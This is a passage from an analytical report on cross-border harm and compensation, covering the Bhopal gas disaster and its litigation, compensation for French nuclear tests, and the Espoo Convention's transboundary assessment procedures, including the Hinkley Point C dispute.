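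The change came through a parliamentary inquiry whose rapporteur was Mereana Reid Arbelot, a deputy from French Polynesia. It began in 2024, stopped when the president dissolved parliament, and resumed in January 2025. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Manuel Valls, ministre des Outre-mer*, the inquiry's chairman credited the restart to her persistence and that of her group. The inquiry held dozens of hearings and sent a delegation to the islands. In June 2025 it concluded that the 1 mSv threshold had unfairly excluded victims and that the state should accept full responsibility instead of offering help out of solidarity.

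Both houses approved the resulting bill unanimously on its first reading in 2026. The government then tried and failed to rewrite it, as LCP's *Indemnisation des victimes d'essais nucléaires* (2026) reports, and the deputies gave it final approval on 1 December. By then, France had recognised 1,545 people as victims, according to LABRATS's *France Pass Landmark Legislation* (2026).

The new law abolishes the dose threshold and reopens rejected claims but tightens some rules on how long people must have stayed in Polynesia, according to Libnanews' *Essais nucléaires français* (2026). The committee had told Buffet that 1,056 people it had turned down might now qualify. Relatives can also claim for their own losses. Boursorama's *Essais nucléaires français en Algérie et en Polynésie* (2026) puts the possible cost at €2.3 billion over 10 to 20 years, compared with the roughly €108 million France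 had paid under the old law by the end of 2025.

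## Bhopal before and after the gas leak

On the night of 2 to 3 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical, escaped from a pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal. It drifted over the poor settlements beside the plant while people slept. The New Indian Express' *42 years on, Bhopal gas tragedy survivors seek justice* (2026) reports at least 5,479 deaths. Survivors' groups believe the true figure is several times higher.

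Bhopal belongs with the other cases because an American chemical company, Union Carbide Corporation, held 50.9 per cent of the shares in Union Carbide India Limited, the firm that ran the plant. India and the United States were therefore both deciding states, although the gas crossed no border. People in Bhopal could vote for both of the Indian governments that had let the plant open. Amnesty International (2024) records that the state of Madhya Pradesh leased the land in 1972 and that the national government licensed the plant to make and store methyl isocyanate (MIC) in 1975. But residents had no influence over the parent company, which had supplied the technology and knew far more about it than they did.

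### Who controlled design and safety

The plant used methyl isocyanate to make an insecticide. A factory can make the chemical in small amounts and use it at once, but this one kept tens of tonnes in large tanks. On the night of the leak, water entered one of the tanks and set off a reaction that heated the contents and forced gas out through a vent. Managers had shut down the refrigeration that kept the tanks cold, and workers had disconnected the flare tower that should have burned off escaping gas. The scrubber that should have neutralised the gas could not cope with the volume.

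India's government argued that a multinational is a single enterprise and that the parent was responsible for what its subsidiary did. Edward Munoz, a former manager of the subsidiary, swore in an affidavit that he had wanted to keep only small amounts of MIC in small containers, and that the Americans had insisted on large tanks. Union Carbide disputed this. As majority owner, it also had great influence over budgets while the plant was losing money and cutting staff.

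Union Carbide replied that it had supplied only the basic process designs, that Indian engineers had worked out the detailed plans, and that by 1984 only Indians were running the plant. The American judge who first heard the case largely accepted this account, although he was deciding where to hold a trial, not who was to blame. In March 1985 Warren Anderson, the company's chairman, said that the plant had been in such poor condition that it should not have been operating. He was criticising the subsidiary, but his remark raises the question of why Union Carbide, the majority owner, had let the plant operate.

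Union Carbide later blamed the disaster on sabotage by a disgruntled employee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Court Affirms Bhopal Deal but Lifts U.S. Firm's Immunity*. Consultants it had hired argued in 1988 that someone had connected a hose directly to the tank, since they thought too little water could have reached it by any other route. Indian investigators thought the water had come from a crew who were washing out nearby pipes and had not sealed off the line to the tank.

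The civil case was settled before trial, so no civil court tested either version. In 2010 a criminal court in Bhopal convicted the Indian subsidiary and seven of its former managers of causing death by negligence. Even if the sabotage account is right, it explains only how the water got in. The leak was so deadly because the tank held so much MIC, the safety equipment was idle and the neighbours did not know what to do.

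### Warnings before the leak

In December 1981 a leak of phosgene, a poisonous gas used in making MIC, killed Ashraf Khan, a worker at the plant. In May 1982 three engineers from the parent company surveyed the plant. They found no imminent danger, but reported that toxic material could escape from the MIC unit and its storage area through equipment failure, operating problems or poor maintenance. Union Carbide maintains that the subsidiary dealt with the findings before 1984 and that none of them had any bearing on the disaster. The survey was confidential, so the people living beside the plant could not read it or ask whether anyone had acted on it.

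A second internal warning never reached Bhopal. In September 1984, company inspectors at Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia, which also made MIC, warned of a possible runaway reaction in the storage tanks there. The company later said it had not passed the warning on because the two plants had different cooling systems. That may be a sound technical reason, but the parent company alone decided what Bhopal needed to know.

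The public warning came from Rajkumar Keswani, a local journalist who had known Ashraf Khan. Keswani investigated the plant for months and published three articles in *Rapat*, a small Hindi weekly, in the autumn of 1982. The most famous headline, cited in Jagran's *Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (2026), described Bhopal as sitting on the mouth of a volcano. Keswani also wrote to the state's chief minister, and he repeated the warning in a national newspaper in June 1984.

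Even without hindsight, Keswani's warning was more credible than the many newspaper predictions of disasters that never happen, because he had named the plant, the chemicals and the danger to the city, and a worker had already died. In December 1982 the state's labour minister told the assembly that there was no danger to Bhopal, and that a factory with so much money invested in it was not a small stone that one could pick up and move. The state depended on the company to assure it that the plant was safe, and it also wanted the investment and the jobs. In 1984 it gave many squatters beside the plant legal rights to stay there, which suggests that it did not take the risk seriously.

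Many residents believed the factory made a kind of medicine for crops. On the night of the leak, the public siren sounded only briefly before workers switched it off, following a procedure meant to avoid alarming the neighbours. People woke choking and ran, often in the direction the gas was moving. Nobody had told them that a wet cloth over the face would give some protection.

Doctors knew little more about the gas. When they asked what it was, the plant's medical officer told them it was an irritant, and for months afterwards specialists argued over whether it had caused cyanide poisoning and whether to give the antidote. In *Union Carbide Corporation v. Union of India* (1989), the Supreme Court of India observed that the chemical was extremely lethal and that no relief procedure based on adequate medical knowledge had been prepared. Farmers near the Trail smelter had been able to see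 and smell what was damaging their crops, but people in Bhopal could not see the danger until it was too late to act.

### The American right-to-know law

The disaster changed the law in the United States sooner than it brought compensation to Bhopal. Americans living near chemical plants asked whether the same thing could happen to them, and in August 1985 a leak at Union Carbide's own plant in Institute sent more than a hundred people to hospital. In October 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which has four main parts:

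- States must set up local committees, including residents and emergency services, to plan for chemical accidents.
- Companies must tell the authorities at once when they release a dangerous amount of a listed chemical.
- They must report which hazardous chemicals they keep on site and in what quantities, and the public can see these reports.
- Many factories must publish the amounts of toxic chemicals they release each year.

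Under such a law, Keswani could have asked for the inventory of the tanks instead of relying on contacts inside the plant, and the hospitals would have had some idea of what to prepare for. But the Act allows companies to withhold the identity of some chemicals as trade secrets, and it gives residents who learn of a danger no power to close the plant.

The Act's larger limit is that it covers only facilities in the United States, so a family in West Virginia gained a right to know about an American company's chemicals that a family in Bhopal did not. India amended its own factory law in 1987 to make operators of hazardous plants inform workers, local authorities and people living nearby. Both reforms leave disclosure to the country where the plant stands, and neither requires a parent company's home government to ensure that people abroad receive the information it guarantees its own citizens.

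### One lawyer for half a million people

Within days of the leak, American lawyers arrived in Bhopal to sign up clients, working for a share of any winnings. Suits on behalf of about 186,000 victims soon reached American courts. India's government responded by taking over the victims' claims, first by an emergency ordinance on 20 February 1985 and then by an Act of Parliament on 29 March, the Bhopal Gas Leak Disaster (Processing of Claims) Act. The Act gave the government the exclusive right, in India and abroad, to represent every victim and to settle on their behalf.

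This rests on the legal doctrine of parens patriae (Latin for "parent of the country"), under which a state acts for people who cannot protect their own interests. Courts have traditionally applied it to children and people with severe mental illness. India extended it to adults who were poor, injured and facing a multinational company.

The Indian government had good reasons to take over the victims' claims. Very few victims could have paid a lawyer, let alone run a case in New York, and thousands of separate suits would have let Union Carbide settle cheaply with the most desperate. The farmers in the Trail case had chosen to join forces for the same reason, but the Bhopal victims lost the right to sue for themselves without being given a choice.

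The government also had its own interests. It might share the blame because it had licensed the plant, and state-controlled financial institutions held 22 per cent of the subsidiary. The Los Angeles Times' *Indian Court to Hear Challenges to Bhopal Pact* quotes Charanlal Sahu, a Bhopal lawyer whose family had breathed the gas, objecting that the government had become the sole representative of all the victims "by a stroke of a pen".

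### From New York to Bhopal

The suits filed in the United States were consolidated before Judge John Keenan in New York, where India's government joined them. India wanted an American trial because American courts awarded higher damages and could force Union Carbide to hand over its documents, and because a judgment there would be easy to collect. To get one, India had to argue that its own courts were too slow and inexperienced for such a case. Union Carbide wanted the case out of the United States and brought in a leading Indian lawyer, who praised India's courts.

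Keenan sided with the company in May 1986. He reasoned that most of the witnesses and evidence were in India, and that India had the greater interest in regulating its own industry. He added that keeping the case would be "yet another example of imperialism". This argument is uncomfortable because he was turning the victims away out of respect for India while its government was asking him to keep their case.

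Keenan dismissed the American case on the condition that Union Carbide accept the authority of the Indian courts. He also required the company to pay whatever those courts awarded, provided the proceedings were fair, but an appeal court struck out that condition in January 1987. Collecting an Indian judgment from the parent company would therefore require another case in the United States.

India sued Union Carbide in the Bhopal district court in September 1986 for about $3.3 billion. That November the company promised to keep unencumbered assets worth $3 billion while the suit lasted, which meant it could pay a large award. In December 1987 the district judge ordered it to pay interim compensation of 350 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), then about $270 million. The state's High Court cut this to 250 crore, and both sides appealed to the Supreme Court.

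### How the Court arrived at $470 million

The appeals concerned only the interim payment, but during the hearings the judges urged both sides to settle the whole dispute. Union Carbide would pay at most $426 million, its earlier offer of $350 million plus interest, and India's attorney general would accept no less than $500 million. They left the figure to the Court, which chose $470 million on 14 February 1989, a seventh of what India had claimed. The settlement ended all civil and criminal proceedings. Nobody had notified the victims as a whole or asked for their views.

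In May the Court published its reasons for the settlement. After four years of litigation, thousands of people were destitute and lawyers were still debating the basic principles of liability. Any judgment would face appeals in India and then have to be enforced in the United States. The judges considered it heartless to make the victims wait. They checked the settlement sum against a rough estimate of 3,000 deaths and about 52,000 serious injuries, with an allowance for smaller claims. The average they allowed for a death was nearly three times what Indian courts usually awarded after a fatal road accident.

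Parliament debated the settlement a week after it was announced, while survivors protested nearby. *Settlement for Payment of Compensation to victims of Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (1989), from the proceedings of the Lok Sabha, India's lower house, records that Madhu Dandavate, an opposition member, called the deal a betrayal and a surrender to a multinational. He said Union Carbide had offered $300 million soon after the disaster, and calculated that with interest this would have grown to about the amount of the settlement. He also said that a person who fell ill later could only "suffer in silence and die in peace".

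Satyendra Narayan Sinha replied for the ruling party that the company had proposed to pay the $300 million in instalments over ten to thirty years, which made it worth perhaps half as much. He also estimated that a trial and appeals would take twenty years, so $3 billion awarded then would be worth roughly $470 million when he spoke. The calculation is correct at an interest rate of about 10 per cent, but his argument assumes that a court would have added no interest for the delay and that Union Carbide, facing a $3 billion case, would never have raised its offer.

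### The ruling on the victims' right to be heard

Sahu and others then asked the Supreme Court to strike down the 1985 Act, arguing that the state could not take away a citizen's right to sue, least of all when it might be partly to blame. The Court decided their case on 22 December 1989, ten months after the settlement. Its reasoning in Supreme Court of India's *Charan Lal Sahu vs. Union of India* (1989) ran as follows:

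1. The victims were in no position, physically or financially, to fight a multinational, so the state could act as their parent and even replace them in court.
2. The government's shareholding did not disqualify it. It was representing the victims, not judging their claims, and nobody else could have done so in a foreign court.
3. The Act told the government to have regard to the victims' views. This meant little unless they heard of a proposed settlement beforehand, so they had a right to notice and a chance to comment.
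4. The government did not need every victim's consent, and an announcement in the press and on the radio could have served as notice.
5. Nobody had given any notice, which was wrong. But setting the settlement aside would only delay relief, and the victims had no new facts that would undermine it.

The settlement therefore stood. The chief justice conceded that "justice has not appeared to have been done" and borrowed a line from Shakespeare about doing a great right by doing a little wrong.

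The first four steps are persuasive. They describe a workable form of representation in which the state speaks for people who cannot speak for themselves, but must ask them first. The fifth step is much weaker. The Court recognised the victims' right to be heard, but then treated their lack of new facts as a reason to leave matters as they were. They lacked new facts partly because nobody had consulted them, and because the government and the company held most of the evidence. According to The Wire, two survivors' organisations had asked the Court to enforce a right to information about the gas's effects on health and the real number of victims.

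The Court promised the victims a further hearing when it reviewed the settlement. Before that review, an election at the end of 1989 brought the opposition to power, and Dandavate became finance minister. The new government supported the victims' challenge to the settlement, though it made no formal challenge of its own. The victims' votes, with those of many other Indians, had changed the position of the government that represented them, but could not change the contract its predecessor had signed.

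### The 1991 review

Venkatachalliah (1991), in the main judgment in *Union Carbide Corporation v. Union of India* on 3 October, rejected as "paternalistic condescension" any claim that the settlement was for the victims' own good. The victims had to receive a hearing, or at least to see that the result was clearly to their advantage. The Court still upheld the settlement because it was not convinced that the money would run out and did not want to return the victims to years of litigation.

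If the judges cancelled the settlement, Union Carbide could take back its money once it had renewed its promise to keep $3 billion in assets, and the victims would have to start again without the settlement money. The survivors' lawyers wanted to reopen the case and keep the fund in India in the meantime, but the Court thought that would be unfair to a company that had paid because of the Court's order.

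The Court did improve the terms. It revived the criminal cases, holding that nobody had given a good reason to drop them. It required India's government to make up any shortfall in the fund and to insure about 100,000 people who had no symptoms yet, including children not yet born, against illness over the next eight years. It also called on Union Carbide and its subsidiary to pay for a hospital of at least 500 beds, which Union Carbide later financed.

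Responsibility for future harm thus passed largely from the company to Indian taxpayers. The Marshallese, whose government had also given up their claims in the Section 177 agreement, had no such guarantee when their fund ran down. The parent company's leaders never stood trial in the criminal cases. Anderson did not appear before the Indian court, which declared him a fugitive. India's request for his extradition was still pending around 2014, the year he died, according to an answer given in the Lok Sabha.

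### What the claimants received

By 29 January 1988, when the government amended its suit, victims had filed 531,770 claims. Dividing $470 million equally among them gives about $884 per claim. The judges knew there were very many claims but suspected that many were baseless or exaggerated, so they relied on hospital records and allowed for only 205,000 cases.

Nobody received $884, partly because the number of claims kept growing. India had registered about 600,000 by 1989, and according to a statement in the Lok Sabha, a new invitation in December 1996 brought in some 400,000 more. Officials rejected nearly half of the total. The awards also depended on how badly each person had suffered, with far more paid for a death than for a minor injury.

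The fund also grew before it was fully paid out. The Department of Chemicals and Petrochemicals' *Bhopal Gas Leak Disaster* dates the first payments to November 1992, nearly eight years after the leak. Meanwhile the money earned interest, and because much of it was held in dollars, its value in rupees rose as the Indian currency fell. By 2004 the remaining balance was about equal to what officials had already paid out, and the Supreme Court ordered them to divide it among the same claimants, which doubled every award. Lok Sabha (2010) gives the number of people compensated as 574,376. The two rounds together came to about 3,058 crore rupees, an average of about 53,000 rupees per person. That was roughly $1,200 at the 2004 exchange rate, though prices in India had risen several times over since the leak.

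The Court's estimates of 1989 and the claims accepted by October 2022 differ widely:

| Type of claim | Cases assumed in 1989 | Average allowed (rupees) | Cases by October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 3,000 | 233,000 | 5,479 |
| Injury of the utmost severity | 2,000 | 400,000 | 23 |
| Permanent disability | 30,000 | 83,000 | 5,125 |
| Temporary disability | 20,000 | 50,000 | 34,343 |
| Minor injury | 50,000 | 20,000 | 527,727 |
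| Loss of property | 50,000 | 15,000 | 555 |
| Loss of livestock | 50,000 | 10,000 | 233 |

The Court was right to doubt many of the claims, but almost three times as many people qualified as it had assumed. Nearly all the additional cases were minor injuries. This may be because the government chose to pay anyone who had been in the affected areas that night. Survivors' groups say instead that officials classed lasting illnesses as minor or temporary. Officials counted about 5,000 cases of permanent disability, compared with the 30,000 assumed in 1989. That fits the groups' account, but the 1989 estimate may simply have been too high. In 1991 the Court found no proof that the medical records understated the injuries. Without good records from the first years, the matter probably cannot be settled now.

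### The 2023 ruling

In 2010, after an outcry over the light sentences in the criminal case, India's government asked the Supreme Court to make Union Carbide pay more. It wanted to keep the settlement but "top up" the amount. Ministers also approved further payments from public funds, including up to 1 million rupees for each death, minus what the family had already received. By 2022 the government's largest calculation of the top-up was almost 140 billion rupees (about $1.7 billion), for undercounted victims, relief work and environmental damage.

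In *Union of India & Ors. Versus M/s. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors*, five judges of the Supreme Court of India refused on 14 March 2023 to increase the Bhopal settlement. They held that a settlement is valid unless it was obtained by fraud, in which case it is void, and that a court cannot uphold a settlement while making one side pay more. They also did not think the fund had been too small, since apart from minor injuries it had covered more than the accepted claims required. The government had told the Court in earlier proceedings that claimants had received more than the law would normally give them.

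The judges harshly criticized the government's conduct. It had opposed survivors' groups when they asked for more money in 2007, then made a similar request itself in 2010. The judges called its failure to take out the insurance the Court had ordered in 1991 "gross negligence". They told it to use the 50 crore rupees still in the fund for any pending claims.

The ruling is hard to fault as contract law, because Union Carbide had paid for a final settlement, but it was harsh on the victims. The government had excluded them from the negotiations, resisted their attempts to reopen the result and failed to insure them, and the judges then counted several of these failures against the request for more money. Survivors' groups had joined the case to argue for a larger sum, but the Court said they were riding on the government's coat-tails. A Madhya Pradesh minister quoted in Outlook India's *37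 years on bhopal gas tragedy victims still await adequate compensation* blamed the governments of 1984 for presenting the victims' case badly. He belonged to a rival party, but the history of the litigation partly supports his claim.

### The waste sent to Pithampur

Union Carbide sold its share of the Indian company in 1994, before the site cleanup was finished. Dow Chemical, which never operated the plant, bought Union Carbide in 2001 and denies any liability for Bhopal. Union Carbide alleged before the Supreme Court that the Indian authorities had made the pollution worse by failing to detoxify the site. Hundreds of tonnes of toxic waste stayed in the abandoned factory while a petition for its removal, filed in 2004, went through the Madhya Pradesh High Court.

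In January 2025, on the Court's orders, the state moved about 337 tonnes of the waste to an incinerator at Pithampur, an industrial town in the same state about 250 kilometres away. Residents there, who had played no part in the disaster, protested in the streets against taking its waste, and two men suffered burns when they tried to set themselves alight. The government replied that the plant was built for hazardous waste and that tests showed it could burn this load safely. Operators finished burning the waste in June.

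The work left about 900 tonnes of ash. An official report in 2025 found no mercury in it, but groups from Pithampur and Bhopal maintain that it contains high levels. According to Free Press Journal's *Jabalpur High Court Seeks Reports On Union Carbide Toxic Residue* (2026), in September 2026 the High Court told state agencies to produce all their reports on the residue within two weeks and give copies to everyone involved in the case. It also invited comments on new tests of the groundwater around the old factory. People exposed to the waste could now examine the government's figures before the judges ruled, which the victims of the gas could not do in 1989.

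The state's pollution control board has since filed another report on mercury. Free Press Journal's *Mercury Alarm Over 900 Tonnes Of Union Carbide Waste Ash In Pithampur* (2026) describes the ash as already in a landfill, but the newspaper's *Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (2026) reported in December that it was still in storage. The petition was still pending then.

The ground beneath the factory was still polluted after the waste was moved. *Bhopal gas tragedy* (Malviya, 2026) reports that four survivors' organisations oppose the state's plan to build a memorial there because construction could hinder investigation of the pollution. They cite studies that found contamination across at least 40 square kilometres, and want an independent assessment and legal action against Dow. On the eve of the anniversary in December 2026, the state's chief minister said the government would ask the public for suggestions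 about the site, according to *Bhopal gas tragedy* (The New Indian Express, 2026). The next day the survivors marched to the factory with ten demands, including pensions and long-term medical care for their children and for people who had drunk the polluted water.

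## How the Espoo Convention gives people across a border a say

The people of Bhopal and Tahiti lacked information that might have protected them. The Espoo Convention is the most developed attempt to give people timely information about dangers from other countries. European and North American governments adopted it in Espoo, Finland, in February 1991, and it took effect in September 1997. Before a government approves a risky project, the convention requires it to study how the project may affect neighbouring countries and to let people there comment.

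Under the treaty, the country that would host the project is the "Party of origin", and a country that the project's effects may reach is an "affected Party". The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose members also include North American and Central Asian countries, runs the treaty's secretariat.

### From notice to final decision

The procedure applies if a project is on the treaty's list and is likely to cause significant harm across a border. The list in the current text, UNECE's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017), has 22 entries, including nuclear power stations, oil refineries, smelters, chemical plants, large dams, wind farms and pig farms with room for more than 3,000 pigs. A major change to an existing plant also counts if it needs official approval. Weapons tests are not on the list, and an unlisted project is covered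 only if the governments concerned agree. The harm must have a physical origin in another member country and not be "exclusively of a global nature".

The treaty then sets out these steps:

1. The Party of origin notifies every government whose country it thinks may be affected. It must do so as early as possible, and no later than it informs its own public.
2. Each of those governments replies by a deadline, stating whether it wants to take part.
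3. The Party of origin supplies the assessment file. This has to describe the likely harm, reasonable alternatives, the option of doing nothing, the methods and data behind the forecasts, and the gaps in knowledge.
4. People in the areas at risk comment or object. Those abroad must have an opportunity equivalent to that of people in the Party of origin.
5. The governments consult each other about the harm and how to reduce it. They may discuss dropping the project.
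6. The Party of origin decides, taking "due account" of the assessment, the comments and the consultations. It sends the affected government its decision and the reasons. If important new information emerges before work starts, either government can ask for talks on revising the decision.
7. Either government can raise the question of monitoring the project afterwards, and they settle together whether to do so. If monitoring points to significant harm across the border, they must consult on how to reduce it.

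The file gives people abroad much more information than most of the populations in the earlier cases had. In 1954 the Trusteeship Council heard only the conclusion of the American comparison of test sites, whereas an Espoo file would have had to describe the alternatives. Readers have reason to be wary of the file, because the Party of origin is responsible for it and may want the project to go ahead. But scientists in the other country can at least test the forecasts if they know the assumptions behind them. The treaty lets governments withhold trade secrets and information whose release would harm national security.

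People also need enough time to read the documents. UNECE's *Guidance on notification according to the Espoo Convention* (2009) advises that a country that normally allows three weeks for consultation might need six or seven when another country is involved, because the documents have to pass through a second government. For one Estonian project, Finns had 30 days to comment on the assessment report, while Estonians had 21. Russians had 60 days to comment on a Finnish project. The guidance found that foreign participation was most effective when it began early, while officials were still deciding what the assessment should cover.

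### What people across the border cannot demand

Neither the affected public nor its government can veto a project. The Party of origin can read every objection, explain why it disagrees and approve the project anyway. It must take "due account" of the comments, so a government that never looked at them would breach the treaty, but the treaty does not specify how much weight they must carry.

A good argument against a veto is that it would let any one neighbour stop a power station that millions of people need, perhaps because that neighbour sells electricity itself or opposes nuclear power on principle. The people near the plant usually face greater risks, and most of them have no veto either. Still, a duty to listen places little burden on a determined government. It probably works best when the government has not yet made up its mind, or when the objection is to a detail that is easy to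 change.

People abroad cannot insist on taking part if their own government declines the invitation or misses the deadline, because steps 3 to 7 then no longer apply. The Finnish Environment Institute's *Guidance on the practical application of the Espoo Convention* (2003) explains that the process stops and the Party of origin decides under its own law whether to carry out an assessment. A lawyer could argue that some duty remains, since the treaty's general promise of an equivalent opportunity for the foreign public does not lapse, but the rules for sending people the file and collecting their comments do.

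Even a government that takes part may inform its people badly. The treaty makes both governments responsible for distributing the environmental assessment documents. When the European Union joined, it declared that each country must inform the public and gather comments on its own territory. This is practical because Swedish authorities know better than Finnish ones how to reach people in Sweden. It also means people depend on their own officials, as Nigerians did for news of French fallout.

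The treaty also provides no compensation. It contains no rules on liability for an accident and creates no court where a resident can sue. Of the five questions this comparison began with, it deals well with the first three, about warning, information and a hearing. It deals weakly with the fourth, about influence on the decision, and does not address the fifth, about redress.

### When governments disagree about the risk

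The Party of origin is the first to judge whether its project may harm a neighbour, so it can avoid the procedure by concluding that serious harm is unlikely. A government that thinks it should have received a notice can demand enough information to discuss the matter. If the two still disagree, either can refer the question to an inquiry commission without the other's consent.

Each side appoints one scientific or technical expert, and those two experts choose a president from outside both countries. If one government refuses to appoint anyone, the head of UNECE appoints an expert instead, and the commission can finish its work even if that government does not take part. The commission should give its opinion within two months, or four at most. The two governments normally split the cost.

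The inquiry commission considers only whether the project is likely to cause significant harm across the border. Its opinion is advisory, and private citizens cannot request an inquiry. Romania used the procedure in 2004 because it and Ukraine could not agree on whether a shipping canal that Ukraine was digging through the Danube delta would cause such harm. In July 2006 the commission concluded unanimously that significant harm was likely, but this came too late to protect the delta from work on the first part of the canal, which Ukraine had opened almost two years earlier.

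A second body, the Implementation Committee, examines whether countries have followed the rules. UN Today, a magazine for United Nations staff, describes the Committee's members as independent experts. The treaty calls the review "non-adversarial and assistance-oriented". It is meant to help a country comply, and the Committee cannot fine anyone or halt a project. The Committee can look into a possible breach on its own initiative, so campaign groups can send it information and hope that it acts, though they have no right to a ruling. It took up the life extension of the French reactor Tricastin 1 after a complaint from Greenpeace, according to campaigners quoted in nuclear-news' *Espoo Convention under pressure* (2026).

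The Committee met six times between February 2024 and October 2025, for three or four days each time. UNECE's *Annotated provisional agenda for the thirteenth meeting* (2025) lists findings on French reactors, a Ukrainian gold mine and a barrier Poland built through the Białowieża forest, on its border with Belarus. The findings then go to the Meeting of the Parties, which includes all the member governments, even the one under review. This resembles the Trusteeship Council of 1954, in which the United States voted on the petition against it.

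The Polish case also shows how governments can use the national security exception. In June 2026 the European Union restated its position on the findings about the forest barrier and backed Poland's "East Shield" border defences. In the Council of the European Union's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2026), a compilation of its statements, it argued that the exception covers such projects. The security concern is serious, but this reading stretches the text, which protects secret information and does not mention exempting whole projects from assessment.

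Governments can take a dispute to the International Court of Justice or to arbitration, but only if both have agreed. Only Austria, Bulgaria, Liechtenstein and the Netherlands have accepted both routes in advance, according to the *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* page in Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's treaty database. Most disputes therefore end with the Committee or in negotiation.

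### Finland's nuclear regulations of 2026

Most consultations are much quieter than these disputes. On 26 May 2026 Finland wrote to Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Austria about eight draft regulations on nuclear safety (Finnish Environment Institute, *Consultation letter in accordance with Article 10 of the Protocol*, 2026). Finland is replacing its nuclear energy law, and its nuclear regulator, STUK, drafted the regulations to go with the new one. They cover where reactors may be built, how operators must prove that designs are safe, how much radioactivity plants may release, how to store fuel and bury waste, and what to do in an emergency.

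The regulations do not approve any reactor, so they fall under the Protocol on Strategic Environmental Assessment instead of the Convention itself, which deals with individual projects. The Protocol, a companion agreement adopted in May 2003, deals mainly with the plans and programmes that shape later projects, and to a lesser extent with policies and legislation. It also requires an assessment when likely significant effects would stay within one country. Finland considered that the regulations would set the framework for later decisions on nuclear projects. It consulted other countries because a serious accident could carry radioactive material across the border.

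The letter to Sweden went to the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency, which published it on its website. Each draft came with an assessment report, and Finland supplied the documents in Swedish, Finnish, English, German and Dutch. People in Sweden could therefore read the proposed limits on radioactive releases in Swedish and send comments to the agency. The agency had until 11 August to forward these with its own comments, which gave the neighbours eleven weeks to respond. STUK is to take account of comments from Finland and abroad when it completes the regulations, but it does not need Sweden's agreement. The regulations should take effect in early 2027.

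Finland had closed its domestic consultation on six of the eight drafts before it sent the letter asking for comments from Swedes. Finns had been able to comment on the release limits since 4 December 2025, nearly six months before the letter. For a reactor or another listed project, the Convention would have required Finland to notify Sweden no later than its own public, but the Protocol requires notice only as early as possible before adoption. The file number dates from 2025, so the neighbours may have had some earlier notice, and STUK could still change the texts.

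Consulting people about general rules lets them comment before anyone has spent billions on a particular reactor, when changing course is still cheap. But few people without technical training will read eight sets of safety rules and eight assessment reports, and a rule on demonstrating the safety of a design is unlikely to alarm them the way a new reactor across the water might. The comments are therefore likely to come mostly from government experts and campaign groups.

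### Which countries the treaty covers

The Convention has 45 Parties, including the European Union. According to UN Today, countries have used the Convention and the Protocol in more than 1,000 cross-border cases. That figure shows that the procedure has become routine, at least in Europe, but it doesn't measure how often the procedure changed a project.

The United States, Russia and Iceland signed the treaty in 1991 but never ratified it. Canada ratified it in 1998 but excluded projects outside the federal government's environmental assessment powers. Eight countries objected, mostly because they could not tell what Canada had agreed to. The treaty lists smelters like the one at Trail, but American farmers across the border could not use its procedure because the United States is not a member. France joined in 2001 but kept French Polynesia outside the treaty until January 2024.

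The list of projects also varies by Party. By September 2025, eight Parties, including the United Kingdom and Belgium, had not ratified the 2004 amendment that lengthened the list. They remained bound by an older list of 17 entries, which leaves out wind farms and the dismantling of reactors.

China, India and Japan cannot yet join the treaty because they are not members of UNECE. The Parties agreed in February 2001 to open it to every member of the United Nations. The United Nations' *Amendment to the Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context*, the official record of ratifications, dates the amendment's entry into force to August 2014 and lists 40 Parties, though people often describe it as still awaiting entry into force. Under its terms, however, the Parties cannot consider any outside application until the amendment is in force for every country that belonged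 to the treaty when they adopted it.

North Macedonia ratified in September 2025, which left only Armenia and the United Kingdom still to do so. Neither had ratified by June 2026, when the European Union urged them to finish before the next Meeting of the Parties, scheduled for 1 to 4 December (Geneva Environment Network, 2026). The European Union also supported Armenia's environment minister as chair of the meeting's high-level session. Until both countries ratify, the treaty stays closed to more than 130 others. After that, any new country would still need the existing members' approval to join.

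### What the law requires where the treaty does not apply

Outside the treaty, people have to rely on general international law, which gives them much less, as the World Court's 2010 ruling on Uruguay's pulp mills shows. The Finnish company Botnia built one of the two disputed mills, and its mill could make about a million tonnes of pulp a year. The Espoo list includes far smaller pulp mills, so Finland would have had to notify its neighbours if it had planned such a mill near a border and expected significant harm across it. Uruguay had no such duty under the convention because neither it nor Argentina was a Party.

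In this case the Court recognised a duty to assess projects that may do significant harm across a border, and this duty binds even countries that have never signed a treaty on the subject. The government must complete the assessment before the project goes ahead and monitor the project's effects once it is running. The Court left each country to decide what its assessments must contain, whereas Espoo requires them to cover alternatives, methods and gaps in knowledge.

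Argentina also argued that Uruguay should have consulted the people living along the river. It relied on the Espoo Convention, the International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles and a set of United Nations environmental principles from 1987. The Court held that these instruments created "no legal obligation to consult the affected populations" for the two countries. It did not rule out that another source, such as a human rights treaty, could create such a duty, and it found that Uruguay had consulted people on both banks. Argentine campaign groups had attended a public meeting in the Uruguayan town of Fray Bentos in December 2004.

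## Disputes over nuclear power stations under the Espoo Convention

Nuclear power stations have caused some of the hardest disputes under the Espoo Convention. The convention requires a government to notify other countries about a project only if it is "likely" to cause significant harm across a border. A reactor releases very little across borders in normal operation, and a severe accident, though it could contaminate several countries, is very unlikely. Governments have therefore argued for years about whether the duty to notify covers reactors.

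Britain approved Hinkley Point C without notifying Ireland or Germany. Belarus did notify Lithuania about its plant at Ostrovets, but never satisfied Lithuania about the choice of site. France let the Tricastin 1 reactor run past 40 years without giving neighbouring countries a chance to comment.

### Hinkley Point C

In March 2013 the British government approved two reactors on the Somerset coast, about 240 kilometres from Ireland. The French company EDF would build them, and they would supply about 7 per cent of Britain's electricity. Britain had assessed the project's likely effects and concluded that they would not extend beyond Somerset and the Severn Estuary, so it saw no need to notify Ireland.

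The campaign group Friends of the Irish Environment and Sylvia Kotting-Uhl, a member of the German parliament, both complained to the Espoo Implementation Committee. Phoblacht's *Britain's failure to consult Irish citizens on nuclear plant breached international law* (2016) describes the Irish group's evidence, a study that Ireland's radiation protection agency published two months after the approval. The agency found that every accident it examined would require controls on food and farming in Ireland, and that the worst would also require people to shelter briefly.

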